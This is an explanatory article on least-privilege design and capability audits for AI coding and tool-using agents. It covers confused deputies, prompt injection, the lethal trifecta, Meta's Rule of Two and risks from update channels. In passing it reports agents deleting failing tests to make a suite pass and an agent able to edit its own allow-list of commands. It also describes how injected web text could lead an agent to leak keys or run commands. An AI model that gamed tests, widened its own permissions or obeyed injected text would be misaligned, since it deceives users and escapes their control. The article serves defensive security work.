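# Least-privilege design and capability audits for software agents with broad system permissions

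## What agent programs can do on a computer, and what least privilege asks

An agent program is software that lets a language model act on a computer by calling tools such as a shell (a text interface for giving commands to the operating system), a file editor or a browser. Software developers use agent programs to write and test code, and other people use them to search mail, summarise documents or operate websites. Many run under the account of the person who starts them and can access whatever that person can. Least privilege is the principle that a program should hold only the privileges its task needs, and only for as long as it needs them. A capability audit checks what a program can do, alone and in combination, against what its task requires and what its vendor declares.

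### How a request becomes an action

The model in an agent program can act on the computer only by writing tool calls, which are structured text requests to run a certain command or open a certain file. The program around the model carries out the requests under the user's account. Anthropic, which develops the coding agent Claude Code, calls this program the harness in *How Claude Code works*.

Anthropic divides the cycle into five steps. The program sends the model the user's request, along with standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools and the conversation so far. The model answers with text, tool calls or both. The program executes the calls and returns the results. These last two steps repeat until the model answers without a tool call, and the program delivers that answer to the user. In Anthropic's worked example, the user types one line asking for a repair to some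 failing tests, and the model chooses every command. Its first tool call runs the tests, and three fail. Its next calls read the two relevant files, edit one of them and run the tests again. All three now pass, and the model's final answer reports the repair in one sentence.

The result of each tool call, including a denial, becomes part of the text the model uses to choose its next call, so the contents of a file or web page can affect what the program does next. Anthropic notes that when the harness denies a call, the model typically tries a different approach or reports that it could not proceed. A rule that blocks one tool therefore achieves little if another tool has the same effect.

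A capability is anything a program can do, such as run a command or send data to a server, whether or not anyone documented it. A permission is an explicit grant by the user, the operating system or a service that allows an action on a resource. Effective authority is everything the program could bring about by chaining its capabilities, and it is usually more than the list of permissions suggests. Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder showed why in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975) by asking whether there is any way a user named O'Hara could get at file X. Answering that requires checking not only O'Hara's access to X, but also whether O'Hara may change the access rule for X, whether O'Hara may change who may change it, and so on.

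*Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) describes a modern case of the same problem, in which a coding agent could edit its own settings, including the list of commands it could run without asking. Its effective authority therefore included every command it could add to that list. The paper proposes preventing the agent from changing such files and requiring a person to approve any change.

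### Four powers

Full user permissions are the broadest power considered here. Suppose a developer asks an agent to correct a spelling mistake on a web page. The task requires access to one file, but the developer's account also gives access to private keys, mail and the company's cloud services. Anthropic's guide to Claude Code states that the program can run "any command you could run" in the terminal. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance, reports in its *Secure Coding with AI Cheat Sheet* (2026) that many developers let agents act without confirmation. According to OWASP, an attacker who takes over such an agent can do as much damage as one who takes over the developer's machine. Vendors add some checks. In recent versions of Claude Code, the starting mode has a classifier review most actions and block the risky ones, but the account the agent uses still has its full permissions.

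Whether an agent can run arbitrary commands is a separate question from whose account it runs them under. A tool that adds calendar entries can do only that, but a shell tool accepts any command the operating system can execute, so an agent that uses it to run a test suite can also use it to delete a folder, install software or publish code. An auditor therefore learns very little about what an agent can do from an inventory that lists only "shell, editor, browser".

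A self-updating program can replace its own code. According to Anthropic, the standard installation of Claude Code checks for new versions at start-up and while running, installs them in the background and switches to them at the next start. A company may therefore be running a different version from the one it examined the day before. Updates are on by default, but users can turn them off or follow a channel that lags by about a week. Turning them off also means that security fixes no longer arrive automatically.

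A long-lived credential is a key, token or login session that stays valid for weeks or longer unless someone revokes it. Anthropic's *Authentication* describes a one-year token for scripts that cannot open a browser to log in. If the token leaked in the first month, whoever found it could use it for eleven more. However, it can only send requests to the model and cannot start a remote-control session. Designers choose a credential's lifetime and its permissions separately, so they can get one right and the other wrong.

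On Linux, Claude Code stores its login credentials in a file that only the user's own account can read. This keeps other people on the machine from reading the file, but by itself it doesn't stop commands the agent runs from reading it, because they run as the same user.

### Least privilege and fail-safe defaults

Saltzer and Schroeder wrote about computers that many people shared, where one customer's program could damage another's files. They knew of no complete method for building a large system without security flaws, and they noted that test break-ins on many general-purpose systems had all succeeded. They offered eight design principles instead, in the paper's first part, *Basic Principles of Information Protection*.

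"The Protection of Information in Computer Systems" states that every program and every user should operate "using the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job", mainly because this limits the damage from an accident or error. This reasoning also applies to an agent that follows a bad plan without harmful intent. In addition, if few programs hold a given privilege, fewer can interact in unintended ways, and investigators have fewer to examine after a misuse. The paper cites the military "need-to-know" rule as an example from outside computing.

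The principle of fail-safe defaults is to base access decisions "on permission rather than exclusion", an idea Saltzer and Schroeder credited to E. Glaser in 1965. The default is no access, and the rules specify the exceptions. *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles* illustrates this with a shop's emergency exit, which outsiders cannot use to enter and insiders may use only in an emergency.

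The argument for this default is that mistakes in the rules get noticed. If an agent has a list of allowed commands and a harmless one is left off, the agent stalls, the user complains and someone fixes the list. If the agent has a list of forbidden commands instead and a dangerous one is left off, everything keeps working and nobody notices the gap until the agent runs that command. Saltzer and Schroeder added that some objects in a large system will always receive too little thought, and that denying access to those is safer.

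Both principles reduce convenience, and their paper accounts for this with another of its eight principles, psychological acceptability, which requires an interface easy enough that people routinely apply the protection correctly. OWASP describes developers who switch off confirmations, which suggests that many agent programs do not yet meet this requirement.

### Ambient authority and the confused deputy

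The agent in the spelling example could open private keys because the account it ran under could, although nobody had granted it that access for the job. Power that a program has merely because it runs under a user's account is called ambient authority.

*The Confused Deputy* (Norm Hardy, 1988) tells a "nearly true story" about a closely related problem at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Its compiler, a program that translates source code into runnable form, was in a directory named SYSX. Customers could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output. The company also wanted statistics on how customers used the language, so it gave the compiler permission to write files in SYSX, which held both the statistics file and the billing records. One customer named the billing file as the destination for debugging output. The operating system allowed the write because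 the compiler had permission to write in SYSX, and the billing records were lost.

The customer had no right to overwrite that file, but the compiler did, and it overwrote the file on the customer's behalf. Hardy attributes this to the compiler running with authority from two sources, the customer and the licence, with no way to specify which to use for a given file. A program that misapplies its own authority for someone who lacks it is therefore called a confused deputy.

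Hardy went through the obvious repairs. The compiler could refuse any file in SYSX, but some people had good reason to send output there. It could refuse the billing file by name, but SYSX held other sensitive files and would gain more. Tymshare did add a way for a program to state which of its two authorities it was using, and soon found applications that needed more than two. The repair he favoured ties the name of a file and the right to write to it together in one unforgeable ticket. The compiler would hold a ticket for the statistics file, and the customer would hand over a ticket for the output file. A customer with no ticket for the billing records would have nothing to hand over. (Hardy's own word for the ticket is "capability", and Saltzer and Schroeder's glossary has the same usage. It is an older and narrower sense than "something a program is able to do".)

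Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) point out in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* that when an agent program acts, the user who asks, the model that picks the action, the software that holds the credentials and the service that receives the request may all be separate parties. A valid credential is therefore very weak evidence that the user wanted a particular action. They conclude that authorization should be checked at each tool call instead of granted broadly at the start.

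### Why agents are a hard case

Tymshare's compiler did the same thing every time, and Hardy could trace the fault to the day the company added the licence. An ordinary program's code determines what it will do, and an analyst can read that code. Christodorescu and colleagues compare agents with phone apps. An Android developer builds an app for a set purpose and picks from a list of permissions, and an outsider can inspect the code to see whether the app needs them. An agent, by contrast, gets its purpose from an instruction typed at run time and chooses its steps as it works.

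The right set of privileges changes with that sentence. In one of their examples, the user asks the agent to add a comment to issue 745 in GitLab, a website where programmers track work, saying that the job is done. Under least privilege, the agent may open that issue and write in its comment box, but may touch nothing else in GitLab or in the user's browser session. If the user then asks for a summary of the same issue, the agent needs to read but not write. The program could wipe the agent's memory and work out fresh privileges, which is secure but loses useful context. It could also keep the context, but then strangers' text may already have influenced the process that sets the new privileges. Christodorescu and colleagues treat this as an open research problem. For a vendor who cannot foresee the tasks, granting every privilege is the easy option.

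The material an agent reads is a further difficulty because it can contain prompt injection, which is text that the model follows as if it were an instruction from its user. The Record, a security news site, gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the software to approve the candidate for interview. The United Kingdom's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* (2025), recommends viewing such attacks as the exploitation of an "inherently confusable deputy". SQL injection hides database commands in ordinary input, and programmers can prevent it by keeping commands and data apart. A language model has no such separation. ITPro quotes the NCSC as saying "there is only ever 'next token'", a token being the small unit of text that a model predicts. The NCSC thinks it very possible that no one will ever fully prevent prompt injection.

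Training models to ignore every instruction that does not come from the user cannot be a complete defence, Christodorescu and colleagues argue, because agents need to take direction from what they read. They learn how to use a tool from its documentation, for example, and an agent summarising one issue may find that it depends on a second and sensibly summarise both. An attack differs in where the text came from and how far it changes the task, and current agents have poor information about where text came from. Training also makes correct refusals only probable. In the paper's illustration, a guard that refuses correctly 99 times in 100 still fails once, and an attacker can exploit that failure.

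Hardy's repair also applies only in part to language models. It relied on a compiler whose code would always use the right ticket for the right file, and nobody can count on a model to do that. The part of the repair outside the deputy still works, because a program cannot misuse a ticket it never received. Infosecurity Magazine reports similar advice from the NCSC, which is to reduce the risk and the impact and, if a system cannot tolerate the remaining risk, to consider whether it should use a language model at all.

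### Three sources of harm

A model can make mistakes without any attacker involved. OWASP lists agents that alter configuration files nobody mentioned and agents that recommend software packages that do not exist. Criminals exploit the second mistake by registering the invented package names and waiting for someone to install them. Restricting the agent's write access to a single folder would have stopped the unrequested edits outside it.

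A model can also be misled by prompt injection. The attacker then directs what the program tries to do, so the damage depends on what the program can reach, and above all on whether it combines private data, untrusted text and a way to send data out, known as the lethal trifecta. Christodorescu and colleagues examined eleven attacks on real products. They classified all eleven as breaking the rule that information should flow only where it is authorised to go, and six as also breaking least privilege. Tighter privileges would have helped in many of these cases, but they do not replace controls on where data goes.

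The third source is the vendor or another supplier, who can change the program after the user has come to trust it. The change can come through an update or through an MCP server, a helper program or remote service that offers tools to an agent through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for such connections. OWASP warns of servers that alter their tool definitions after the user has approved them. There are many suppliers. Surapani and colleagues cite a count of 177,436 agent tools in public MCP repositories, created between November 2024 and February 2026. The change may be hostile, but it may also be a careless release or an undisclosed function, one that the vendor's documentation and release notes do not mention. Hardy noted in passing that whoever runs a program lends it their authority, and that the Trojan horse, a harmful program disguised as a useful one, depends on this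 weakness.

The source of harm affects which defences can work. Better training may reduce mistakes and make injection harder, but it can't stop a supplier from rewriting the software around the model. A permission check inside the agent program has the same weakness, because an update to the program can change the check. Limits enforced from outside hold against mistakes, injection and supplier changes, provided the agent program cannot alter them. One such limit is a sandbox, a boundary outside the model that restricts which files, processes and network addresses a program can reach. An egress control restricts which network destinations the agent may contact. A credential broker is a separate service that uses a secret on the agent's behalf, so that the agent never holds it.

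Permission limits cannot prevent some harm. For example, OWASP describes agents that make a failing test suite pass by deleting the tests. An agent asked to repair a project needs write access to the project, which contains the tests.

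## Listing everything the program can do

An audit starts with an inventory, a table with one row for each of the agent's capabilities. An agent can usually do more than its permissions list shows, so copying that list is not enough. For each capability, the auditor records which resource it reaches, who can trigger it, whether it is default-on (active after installation or an update without the user choosing it), whether the user can see it and switch it off, and whether its use is logged.

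The user, the model, a timer or the vendor's servers may trigger a capability. If the model can trigger it, anyone whose text the model reads may also be able to do so through prompt injection. Users may be able to see a permission without being able to withdraw it. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), a survey of 21 papers and open-source systems and five commercial agents, found that most commercial agents gave users continuing control over permissions, while few research systems let users edit or revoke what they had granted. The log's location also matters, because an agent that runs under the user's account can alter any log file that account can write to.

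### An invented example

In this invented example, a developer runs a coding agent on her laptop, under her own account and without a sandbox. The laptop also holds her mail, her private keys, several other projects and a one-year token for the service that hosts her company's code.

| Capability | Resource it reaches | Who can trigger it | Default-on? | Can the user see it and switch it off? | Logged? |
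|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the project | Every file in the project folder | The model | Yes | Visible, no switch | Yes |
| Write the project | Every file in the project folder | The model | No, she allowed it for this folder | Visible, has a switch | Yes |
| Run commands | Every program her account can run | The model | Yes | Visible, has a switch | The command, but not its effects |
| Read the home directory | Mail, private keys, other projects | The model | Yes | Not visible, no switch | Only reads through the file tool |
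| Contact any server | Any internet address | The model, the program itself | Yes | Not visible, no switch | No |
| Read web pages | Any public page | The model | No, she turned it on | Visible, has a switch | The page address |
| Use stored tokens | The company's code | Any command the agent runs | Yes | Not visible, but she can revoke the token at the service | By the service only |
| Update itself | The program's own files | The vendor | Yes | Visible, has a switch | The version number only |

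The rows overlap. If the developer switches off "read web pages", the agent can still download a page by running a command. A separate step of the audit covers what the capabilities can do together.

### Three lists and how to make them

To fill in such a table, an auditor makes three lists of capabilities by different methods and compares them.

The declared list comes from the vendor's documentation, the settings screens and any manifest, which is a file where a developer lists the resources a program needs. MCP servers can also attach hints about what each tool does. An auditor can compile this list just by reading, but the declarations are often missing or wrong. Pandey, Singh and colleagues (2026) examined 6,309 agent skills from two online marketplaces in *Beyond Maliciousness*. A skill is a folder of instructions, sometimes with scripts, that an agent loads and follows with whatever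 privileges its session already has. A skill's header can list the tools it uses, but of the 6,061 skills with a readable header, only 770 (12.7%) listed any.

The researchers had a language model read each skill's files and infer what the skill could do, then compared the result with the capabilities listed in its header. Of the 770 skills, 59% left out at least one kind of capability, 39% listed at least one that their files did not appear to use, and 22% matched. Some skills made both errors. The skills most often left out shell access and network connections.

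Studies of phone apps and browser extensions had found that developers made the opposite error and requested more permissions than they needed. Pandey and colleagues attribute the difference to enforcement. A phone stops an app from using a permission it did not request, so leaving one out breaks the app. The skill header restricts nothing, and in at least one major agent it only removes the confirmation prompts for the listed tools. It also has no term for reading credentials. These figures come from a scanner built by Metano Labs, where three of the five authors work, and no outside party has evaluated it.

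If a vendor supplies no manifest, an auditor can draft one from the source code. Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues (2025) automatically generated manifests for popular MCP servers in *AgentBound* and sent 96 of them to the servers' developers. Those who replied judged 80.9% correct without changes, so a generated manifest still needs a human check.

The observed list comes from monitoring files, processes and network connections during normal work. The agent's own log is a poor substitute because it may record that the agent ran a script but not which files the script opened. *AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes a monitor that works from outside the agent. It uses eBPF, which runs small, checked programs inside the kernel, the core of the operating system. The monitor tracks the agent's process and all its descendants, the processes it starts directly or indirectly, and records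 the files they open, the programs they run and the addresses they contact. It also captures the agent's exchanges with the model in unencrypted form, so an investigator can match each action to the model output that preceded it. In three coding tasks, each run three times, the monitor slowed Claude Code by 2.9% on average.

*Agent-Warden* (2026) describes a newer kernel-level monitor for an agent's processes and ordinary files. Its design assumes that nobody hostile controls the kernel. An agent with administrator rights could make that assumption false, so the auditor should check for those rights before trusting the recording.

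Monitoring misses anything an agent can do but doesn't do while it is being monitored. Pandey and colleagues ran nearly all the skills in an isolated test environment. About half had files that could use a shell, but the researchers saw shell use in only about one in twelve. One family of skills contained a setup script that would have changed the agent's permanent configuration, but no test run started it because none of the skills' other files mentioned it.

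Monitoring can also pick up activity unrelated to the program. For a smaller group of skills, the researchers also ran the agent without the skill. Shell use appeared in every one of these control runs, so shell use in the main runs could not be attributed to the skill. An auditor of the laptop agent needs a similar baseline, recorded with the agent closed. The main recording should include at least one update and one night when the agent is given no work, because the vendor or a timer can trigger some capabilities without the user.

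The reachable list covers everything the account and its stored logins allow, whether or not the agent ever does it. The auditor lists the files the account can open or change, the programs it can run and the addresses it can contact. They then find every stored key, token and login session and look up what each one permits at the service that issued it. Local MCP servers also belong on the list because, as Bühler and colleagues point out, many run with the agent's own operating-system privileges.

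A single token can add many capabilities to the list. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) describes a coding assistant connected to GitHub, a code-hosting service, through an older type of token. The assistant can use about 40 tools, including 16 that can write, in every repository (a store for one project's code) the user can access. Summarising the open issues of one repository takes two read-only tools.

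Parkinson and colleagues define effective authority at a given moment, so the list of what the agent can reach needs a date. If the developer logs in to a new cloud service on Tuesday, the agent may have access to that service from then on, even though nobody changed the agent.

### What a gap between two lists means

Suppose the monitor records the example agent contacting an address that the vendor never declared. The cause may be an undisclosed function, a command the developer asked for, or a function documented on a page the auditor missed. The process record narrows this down by showing whether the agent program or one of its commands opened the connection. Bühler and colleagues give a malicious example, an MCP server offered as a Google Maps lookup tool whose code sent requests to a different address. A declared list of permitted addresses, enforced from outside the server, would have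 blocked those requests.

A function that the vendor declares but the monitor never records is usually less worrying than an undeclared one. It may be rarely used or switched off, or the recording may have been too short to capture it. The auditor can trigger it deliberately and watch what it does.

Capabilities that the agent has but was never observed using are the main candidates for removal. In a month of work, the invented agent might read one settings file in the home directory, but it could read everything there. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, gives a similar example in which a file tool gets access to the whole home directory although it needs only one project folder. It also describes permissions that accumulate as servers gain features and remain after those features are removed.

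Every action the program is observed taking should be on the list of actions it can take. If one is missing, the auditor may have overlooked a login stored in an unusual place or a helper process that runs under a different account.

When the reachable and declared lists differ, the installation is often the cause. A vendor cannot list the private keys on a user's laptop, so the agent's access to them is ambient authority, and the person who installs the agent has to limit it. The vendor may also declare a function that the agent's account cannot perform. In that case, either a restriction is working or the documentation describes a different version, and comparing the versions would show which.

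### Five levels of privilege

An inventory row such as "use stored tokens" does not specify how finely someone could limit the capability. Surapani and colleagues distinguish five levels at which a designer can apply least privilege. Summarising the open issues in one GitHub repository can illustrate all five.

1. **Which tools are visible.** The agent sees the two reading tools and none of the other 38 or so. Iyer and Babu (2026), in *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive*, treat each visible tool as temporary authority. An agent that summarises an email, for example, has no need of tools that send or delete mail. Hiding them protects the user only if the surrounding program also refuses calls to hidden tools.
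2. **Whether this step needs the tool.** The agent has to list the issues before it can read them one by one. If the user later asks it to post the summary as a comment, the commenting tool becomes available at that step and not before.
3. **The arguments.** These are the details the model fills in, such as the repository, recipient, file path or amount. A reading tool is harmless when the model points it at the public issue list, but not when the model points it at a private repository. *ToolMinimize* (2026) describes a check at this level, which examines each call after the model has written the arguments and before the tool runs.
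4. **The data returned.** The tool can return the text of each issue and leave out the reporters' email addresses. The model can't leak what it never received.
5. **What passes to a sub-agent.** A sub-agent is a second agent that the first one starts for part of the job. One that sorts the issues by topic needs their text but not the token.

Limits at one level do not replace limits at the others. Surapani and colleagues warn that a shorter list of tools leaves each remaining tool with its full power, and Iyer and Babu acknowledge that their method does not stop an agent from passing bad arguments to an authorized tool. The shell is the extreme case because almost every step of a coding task needs it and it accepts any command. For "run commands" in the invented inventory, nearly all the useful limits have to be on the arguments or in a sandbox.

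Limits can also disappear when one agent hands work to another. Surapani and colleagues describe a user who lets an agent summarise invoices in an inbox. Text in one message asks for a payment. The agent passes the request to a finance sub-agent without passing on the read-only limit, and the payment service receives a valid credential and pays.

### Measuring excess privilege

A simple measure of excess privilege is the share of granted permissions that the program did not use:

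excess privilege = (granted − used) ÷ granted

Suppose the token on the example laptop carries 40 permissions and the agent used 9 of them in a month. The unused share is (40 − 9) ÷ 40, or 77.5%.

This figure is an upper bound, because some unused permissions may be needed, but only rarely. A permission to withdraw a faulty release might go unused for a year and then matter a great deal. If 3 of the 31 unused permissions are of this kind, the true excess is 28 out of 40, or 70%. The bound holds only if the agent needed every permission it used. If it used one by mistake or because of prompt injection, that permission is not counted as excess, so the figure may be too low.

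Cloud providers offer tools for such comparisons. The Amazon Web Services (AWS) documentation page *IAM Access Analyzer findings* defines unused permissions as those a role did not use within a chosen window. A longer window catches more of the rare uses, and AWS keeps records for at least 400 days of which services an account tried to use, long enough to include a yearly task. Its records of individual actions cover administrative actions, such as creating or deleting a resource, but not operations on the data inside it. An administrator who took a missing entry as proof of disuse could therefore remove a permission that a program needs every day. The service-level records also include attempts that AWS refused, so an entry does not prove that the access succeeded.

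An auditor can estimate from a program's code which permissions it requires, without waiting for the program to use them. *Permissions on the Loose* (2026) did this for 789 serverless applications, programs made of small functions that run on a cloud provider's machines. Developers had granted 538,390 permissions in total, and the analysis found that the applications required 1,896, so 99.65% of the granted permissions were unnecessary. The medians were less extreme, at 9 granted and 1 required. Much of the total came from wildcards, rules that each grant a whole family of permissions. This method counts rarely used permissions as required, as long as the analysis finds the code that uses them.

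The simple measure gives every permission the same weight, whether it allows reading a public page or deleting a company's code. *Ajar* (2026), which measures how much unneeded privilege a defence leaves open, weights each unneeded action by its harm. A reversible read or draft that affects only the user counts as 1, a reversible action that affects someone else as 3, an irreversible action that affects only the user as 9, and an irreversible action that affects other people or money as 27. With these weights, 31 unused permissions that allow only reading score 31. If one of them instead allows an irreversible payment, the score rises to 57, while the simple measure stays at 77.5%.

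Both measures can also miss ambient authority. Nobody granted the invented agent access to the private keys in the home directory, so that access is not among the 40 permissions. Removing all 31 unused permissions from the token would leave the keys just as exposed. For a program that runs under a user's account, the auditor therefore needs to compare what the program uses with the full list of what it can reach.

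## Judging permissions in combination

A reviewer who considers each row of the invented laptop agent's inventory separately could approve three permissions that together let a stranger obtain the developer's private keys. The first is reading web pages, which looks harmless because the pages are public. The agent also has to read some settings files in the home directory and contact servers to download software packages. With all three permissions, text on a web page can direct the model to read the keys and send them out, a danger not listed in any row.

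Checking every combination of capabilities is impractical. Eight capabilities form 247 combinations of two or more, and twenty form more than a million, most of them harmless. An auditor can instead write a short list of rules describing the known ways in which capabilities combine, and apply it mechanically.

### Calculating effective authority

Each rule has the form "whoever holds A and B can obtain C", although some rules need only one condition and a few results are harms instead of capabilities. Effective authority is the closure of the agent's capabilities under these rules, meaning the smallest set that contains all the capabilities and to which no rule can add anything. The calculation has three steps:

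1. Start with S₀, the capabilities in the inventory.
2. Form S₁ by adding the result of every rule whose conditions are all in S₀. Form S₂ from S₁ in the same way, and so on.
3. Stop when a round adds nothing.

The table below gives one possible set of rules for the laptop agent, assuming the operating system keeps the one-year token in a password store and releases it only to commands, so reading the home directory does not reveal it. The "update controller" is whoever controls the channel through which new versions reach the laptop.

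| Conditions | Result |
|---|---|
| Run commands | Read the project, write the project, read the home directory |
| Run commands + contact any server | Read web pages |
| Read web pages | Contact any server, because a requested address can carry data |
| Read web pages | Outsiders can steer the agent through prompt injection |
| Read the home directory + contact any server | Private files can leave the laptop |
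| Outsiders can steer the agent + private files can leave | **Outsiders can obtain private files** |
| Outsiders can steer the agent + run commands | **Outsiders can run commands as the developer** |
| Outsiders can run commands + use stored tokens | **Outsiders can change the company's code** |
| Update itself + private files can leave | **The update controller can obtain private files** |
| Update itself + run commands | **The update controller can run commands as the developer** |
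| The update controller can run commands + use stored tokens | **The update controller can change the company's code** |

The first round adds three results to the eight capabilities: outsiders can steer the agent, private files can leave the laptop, and the update controller can run commands. The second round adds four more. Outsiders can obtain private files and run commands, and the update controller can obtain private files and change the company's code. The third round adds only that outsiders can change the company's code. The fourth adds nothing, so the calculation ends with 16 entries, six of which are the harms in bold.

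The auditor can then remove one capability at a time and repeat the calculation. Removing "run commands" eliminates four of the six harms, removing "update itself" eliminates three, and revoking the stored token eliminates two. Removing any of the other five eliminates none, because the rules add the capability back. For example, if the developer blocks "contact any server" but leaves the web tool on, the agent can still send data out by putting it in the address of a page it requests.

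Even if the agent couldn't run commands, it could still leak private files through its file and web tools. Something outside the program would also have to enforce the restriction on commands, as with any limit.

A coding agent is of little use without a shell, so the designer may prefer to break a rule rather than remove a capability. If a sandbox confines both the commands and the file tool to the project folder, running commands no longer gives access to the home directory, and the agent cannot leak the mail and keys stored there. If the sandbox also hides the password store, nobody can use the token through the agent. The agent keeps its shell, but outsiders and the update controller can do far less with it.

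The calculation finds only combinations that someone has written down. It also assumes that prompt injection always succeeds, so it describes the worst case. An auditor who adds an MCP server to the inventory should add any rules that its tools require and run the calculation again.

### The lethal trifecta

The reviewer who checked permissions row by row missed the combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally. Willison (2025) named this combination the "lethal trifecta" in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*.

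External communication and exposure to untrusted content are both easy to overlook. Willison counts any tool that can make a web request as a means of external communication, including one that loads an image or offers the user a link to click. An email tool gives the agent access to private data, and it also lets anyone who knows the address send the agent untrusted text.

Willison lists more than a dozen products that had this weakness between 2023 and 2025. The vendors fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by closing the route by which data could leave. Nobody can do the same for a user who builds an agent from several suppliers' tools, because no supplier sees the whole combination. Willison criticizes the Model Context Protocol (MCP) for encouraging this kind of mixing. A single server can also have all three properties. GitHub's official MCP server could read issues that strangers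 had filed, read private repositories and publish proposed code changes.

He advises users to avoid the combination entirely. Like Christodorescu and colleagues, he puts little trust in defences that only usually work, such as products advertised as catching 95% of attacks. Later research by Nasr, Carlini and colleagues supports him. They tested twelve published defences in 2025 and found that attackers who adapted to a defence could usually defeat it.

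### Meta's Rule of Two

The trifecta covers only data theft. A stranger can also mislead an agent into deleting a project or making a payment, which does harm without sending private data anywhere. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (October 2025) covers these cases too.

Meta took its two-out-of-three idea from Chromium's *The Rule Of 2*, a guideline for programmers working on the open-source project behind Google's Chrome browser. Willison (2025), in *Chromium Docs*, dates the guideline to 2019. It allows code to have at most two of these properties: untrustworthy inputs, an unsafe programming language and high privilege. In an unsafe language, such as C or C++, a programming mistake can let hostile input corrupt the computer's memory. A programmer whose code has all three properties can rewrite it in a safer language, run it in a sandbox or accept only input that provably comes from a trusted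 source. Chromium counts any process that runs under a person's account as highly privileged, which would include the laptop agent.

Meta kept the limit of two and replaced the properties:

- **A:** the agent can process untrustworthy inputs.
- **B:** the agent can access sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** the agent can change state or communicate externally.

"Changing state" means altering something, such as a file, a setting or a bank balance. An agent may have at most two of these properties within a session, the period in which the model keeps the same conversation in view. If a task needs all three and the agent can't start a new session partway through, Meta requires supervision, either by a person who approves actions or by "another reliable means of validation".

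Meta illustrates the rule with an imaginary email assistant that reads incoming mail, searches the inbox and sends replies. The assistant has all three properties, so an attacker could use a spam message to make it forward the inbox to a stranger. The designer could remove A by letting it read mail only from trusted senders, or remove B by running it in a test environment with no real data. To restrict C, the designer could let it send mail only to trusted recipients or only after a person has checked the draft.

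Three further cases, also hypothetical, each keep a different pair:

| Agent | Keeps | How Meta limits the remaining property |
|---|---|---|
| Travel assistant with the user's personal details | A and B | A person confirms every booking or payment, and the agent opens only addresses that trusted sources returned |
| Web research assistant | A and C | The browser runs in a sandbox without saved logins, and the agent receives little private information |
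| Coding agent inside a company | B and C | A filter screens material by its author, and people review anything it blocks by mistake |

The travel assistant can still make bookings, and the research assistant still receives the user's request, so in practice Meta often narrows a property instead of removing it. mbgsec's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), a security practitioner's commentary on Meta's post, welcomes narrowing as an alternative to blocking one part of the trifecta outright.

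In the same commentary, mbgsec doubts that designers can always separate A from B. An inbox mixes spam with private emails, and the assistant would have to tell them apart before reading them. The company's coding agent relies mainly on screening code by author to avoid property A, but mbgsec says this sounds very difficult because most commits carry no signature to prove who wrote them.

An agent can sometimes change which two properties it has during a session. Meta gives the example of an agent that first browses the internet without private data, then loses the ability to communicate and gains access to internal systems. The switch has to be one-way because the web pages remain in the model's context, and restoring communication would then bring all three properties together.

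### Two properties can still do harm

Willison (2025), in *Prompt injection*, welcomed the addition of state changes but objected that Meta's original diagram labelled every pair of properties "safe". An agent that reads untrusted text and can change state may do damage even without access to private data. He added that making an exception for that pair would spoil the rule's simplicity.

Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that property B covers any sensitive system, whether or not it holds private data. An agent without B can therefore change only things that do not matter to its user's security, such as files in a tightly sealed sandbox. According to Willison, Meta also changed "safe" to "lower risk" in the diagram.

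Ayzenberg's reply answers the objection, but it makes the result depend on what the auditor counts as sensitive. The project folder on the laptop may contain nothing secret, but if the company ships the code in it to customers, an unwanted change could be serious, so the folder belongs under B. A designer who classified the folder by secrecy alone would wrongly conclude that the agent had only two properties.

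The other pairs also carry risks. An agent with B and C reads only trusted material but can still delete a production database by mistake. An agent with A and B cannot act on its own, but a hostile web page can still lead it to give its user a false answer. Meta acknowledges that its rule does not cover agent mistakes, excessive privileges or misinformation in an answer, and calls the rule a supplement to least privilege. It also warns against treating the rule as a "finish line", since a user may approve a warning without reading it.

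### Testing an agent that has a shell

The laptop agent fails both tests. It reads public web pages, can open the developer's mail and private keys, and can contact any server. It can also change files and use the company's token.

Turning off other tools does not change this result, because the shell alone can supply all three properties. A reviewer who assigned one property to each tool would miss two of the shell's. The closure calculation avoids this error because its rules add back whatever the shell makes possible.

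Under Meta's rule, the developer may therefore use this agent only with supervision unless she limits it from outside. She could approve each command herself, although a coding task may involve dozens. She could instead let a classifier approve them, but it would have to be a reliable means of validation, which is hard to achieve. Willison (2026) describes a case in which a classifier allowed a malicious process to start and then blocked the command meant to stop it.

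For unattended coding agents, Willison endorses advice to use a sandbox, restrict network access and keep home directories, keys and cloud credentials out of reach. This mainly removes access to sensitive systems and private data, which Meta labels B. The agent can still read strangers' text and run commands, but the commands affect little beyond the project. The developer has to review the project's code before anyone relies on it.

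### Who controls the updates

Suppose the developer uses a perfect filter to restrict the laptop agent to text that she or her colleagues wrote. The agent now has only B and C, so it satisfies Meta's rule and avoids the trifecta, but the update controller can still act as the developer.

This power comes from three capabilities together. Self-updating lets the update controller decide what code the agent program contains, and command execution lets that code start any program the developer's account can run. In the calculation above, these two produce "the update controller can run commands as the developer". The stored token makes the company's code service accept the resulting requests as the developer's, which produces "the update controller can change the company's code". None of this requires prompt injection or any action by the model.

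Both tests miss this because they check for hostile text that reaches the model, whereas an update replaces the software around it. Chromium allows highly privileged code to process data from a verified update channel, on the grounds that the data comes from a trustworthy company. That is reasonable for a browser maker trusting its own updates. But a signature doesn't show what an update does, only who released it, and a customer auditing someone else's agent can't assume the same trust in that company.

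The vendor normally controls updates, but a dishonest employee or an intruder who has taken over the release process could also control them. Willison (2026), in *Clinejection*, reports a researcher's account of how prompt injection against an issue-sorting agent could compromise production releases of Cline, a coding agent. A vendor that fails to separate untrusted text from powerful tools in its own systems can therefore endanger all its customers.

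Restricting any one of the three capabilities breaks the combination. If updates wait for the developer's approval, the update controller cannot choose when to act. If a sandbox restricts the program, it also restricts any new version. If the token is gone, the update controller may still damage the laptop but cannot use that token to change the company's code.

### Older results on combined permissions

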